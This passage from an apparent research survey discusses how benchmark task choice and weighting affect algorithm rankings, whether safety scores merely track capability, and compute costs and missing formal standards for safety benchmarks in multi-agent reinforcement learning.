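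The choice of tasks in a benchmark often changes which method ranks first. Dehghani and colleagues call this the "benchmark lottery". They ranked about 55 language models on every possible set of four tasks from SuperGLUE, a language benchmark with eight tasks. Six different models ranked first across the 70 sets.

Rankings were unstable in reinforcement learning too. Dehghani and colleagues compared, on 46 Atari games, seven algorithms that learn from recorded data. They measured how well the ranking on each game matched the overall ranking, using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was only 0.49 on the Atari games and 0.54 on nine simulated control tasks.

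The weight of each task can also affect the ranking. *BenchScope* (2026) examined a leaderboard that combines six tests of language models and tried 10,000 random sets of weights. The leader changed in 38% of the trials, and 23 different models came first at least once.

Broad groupings in benchmark rankings are more stable than first place. When *BenchScope* removed the most redundant test, the leader fell to fourth, but nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. A benchmark can therefore often separate good algorithms from poor ones even when it can't identify the best. *Position* (2026), a paper on claims of record-breaking results, cites a forecasting benchmark whose confidence intervals show that the leading models are often statistically indistinguishable.

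Designers can also choose tasks more systematically. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) treats task selection as a search for a small set that ranks algorithms in the same order as a larger pool. This would save computing, but a set chosen to match the ranking by return might leave out the few tasks on which teams break safety limits. For safety, the set would also have to match the ranking by violations.

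An operator has a simpler way to avoid the benchmark lottery. Someone who runs one power grid can give most weight to tasks that resemble it, and doesn't need to consider which algorithm performs best on average across robots, card games and traffic.

### Could a safety score just measure capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, argue that many safety benchmarks for AI models mostly measure general capability. Developers can then present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. To test for this, Ren and colleagues followed three steps:

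1. They collected the scores of many models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and medical knowledge, and put them on a common scale.
2. They found the single weighted combination of those scores along which the models differ most, known as the first principal component. This gave each model one capability score. For 26 chat models, it accounted for 70.8% of the variation.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark.

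For MT-Bench, which tests how well a model's answers match human preferences, the correlation was 78.7%. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, it was 62.1%. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two "alignment" tests were hardly distinct from capability tests. Ren and colleagues treat a correlation below 40% as low and recommend reporting this correlation for every new safety benchmark.

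The same check is easy to run in MARL, with normal return in place of the capability score. For n algorithms, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an algorithm's rank on return and its rank on safety. The table applies it to Zheng and colleagues' results for moving a package past one obstacle.

| Algorithm | Rank by return | Rank by episodes without a violation | Rank by safe success |
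|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| SafeDiSTL | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| MACPO | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Correlation with return | – | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Four algorithms are far too few for a firm conclusion, but the difference makes sense. A team must be able to do the task to succeed safely, so the safe success rate partly measures ability. This is a good reason to report the violation rate beside it.

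A measure with a high correlation can still be useful. A more capable team may cause fewer blackouts, which benefits an operator whatever the reason. The correlation matters when a group claims that a particular safety technique caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since a test that produced random numbers would also have a low correlation.

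Their results come from chat and image models, and there appears to be no comparable study of MARL safety benchmarks. The closest evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who found a weak link between normal return and robustness to severe disturbances. This suggests that severe tests add more information beyond what ordinary performance shows.

### Would one standard narrow research?

Shared benchmarks could narrow the range of methods that research groups study, and reviewers may make this worse. Dehghani and colleagues describe how reviewers come to expect results on certain benchmarks whether or not they suit the method. A completely new approach then has to compete immediately with methods that others have refined for years. In GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, seven of the eight tasks require comparing two or more pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this favours the Transformer,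 the network design behind today's language models, and that other equally sensible tasks might have encouraged other designs. The many variations on QMIX that followed SMAC look like a similar case.

Having no shared benchmark also causes problems. Dehghani and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, which suggest products or films. Researchers in that field split the same datasets in different ways and use different measures, so nobody can say with confidence which method to use. In one case, the ranking of the same methods reversed when the measure changed.

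A standard narrows research less if it fixes how groups report results but lets them choose algorithms and add tasks. PettingZoo shows that this is possible, since it uses the same interface for power grids, board games and business negotiations. Reviewers can help by treating the score on a common benchmark as a basic check, as Dehghani and colleagues suggest, rather than expecting every paper to achieve the top score.

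### Who can afford the tests?

Large safety studies need more computing power than most university groups have. Li and colleagues used about 230,000 GPU-hours, or 26 years on one graphics card. Marchesini and colleagues used about 120,000 CPU-hours, mostly with five training runs per method, so ten runs would have taken roughly twice as long.

If the developers publish their raw results, other groups can test a new algorithm by training only that algorithm, without repeating the whole study. Even that can take a lot of computing. Li and colleagues report 34 configurations. If each used the same amount of computing, testing one more on all 18 tasks would take about 6,800 GPU-hours, or five weeks on eight GPUs.

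Faster simulators help more. *PowerMarketJax* (2026), a benchmark in which many agents bid in electricity markets, runs up to 33 times faster than versions on ordinary processors. It can simulate 1,024 markets with 1,200 participants each at over 27,000 steps per second. At that rate, the 30,000 month-long grid episodes needed to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about two and a half hours. *MARL-BattleGrounds* reports about a million training steps per minute on one graphics card, so ten runs of its strongest baseline, at 250 million steps each, would take less than two days.

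These speeds may not carry over to every safety problem. Grid simulators have to solve the power flow equations at every step, and a fast version may leave out details that cause real failures. A faster simulator also doesn't shorten the time spent on learning. If simulation takes 95% of the training time, making it 33 times faster speeds up training only about 13 times.

Small abstract environments are another option. Pant and Yu spent $10,500 on 6,720 training runs, or about $1.56 each, to test 16 algorithms in 20 environments with three types of reward and seven seeds. A small group could use tasks like these to discard weak ideas before paying for a realistic grid.

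### Is there a formal standard?

None of the protocols, benchmarks and libraries described here is a formal standard. *MARL-BattleGrounds* states that statistical standards for reporting reinforcement-learning results exist, but the sources it cites for them are research papers, including the 2022 protocol.

Standards bodies have published documents on AI more generally. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, but it sets no test or pass mark for teams of learning agents. The international bodies ISO and IEC have a joint series, ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks, which is a narrower subject than the behaviour of a team. It is unconfirmed whether IEEE, ISO/IEC, NIST or any similar body has issued or begun a standard specifically for multi-agent learning.

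Existing engineering standards still apply to the equipment the agents control. For example, the IEEE grid code that Wang, Xu and colleagues followed in their voltage study covers the solar equipment but has no test for whether six learned controllers work safely together. Until a formal standard includes one, a grid operator can set its own standard by writing the test tasks, the number of training runs and the cost limits into its contracts with suppliers.
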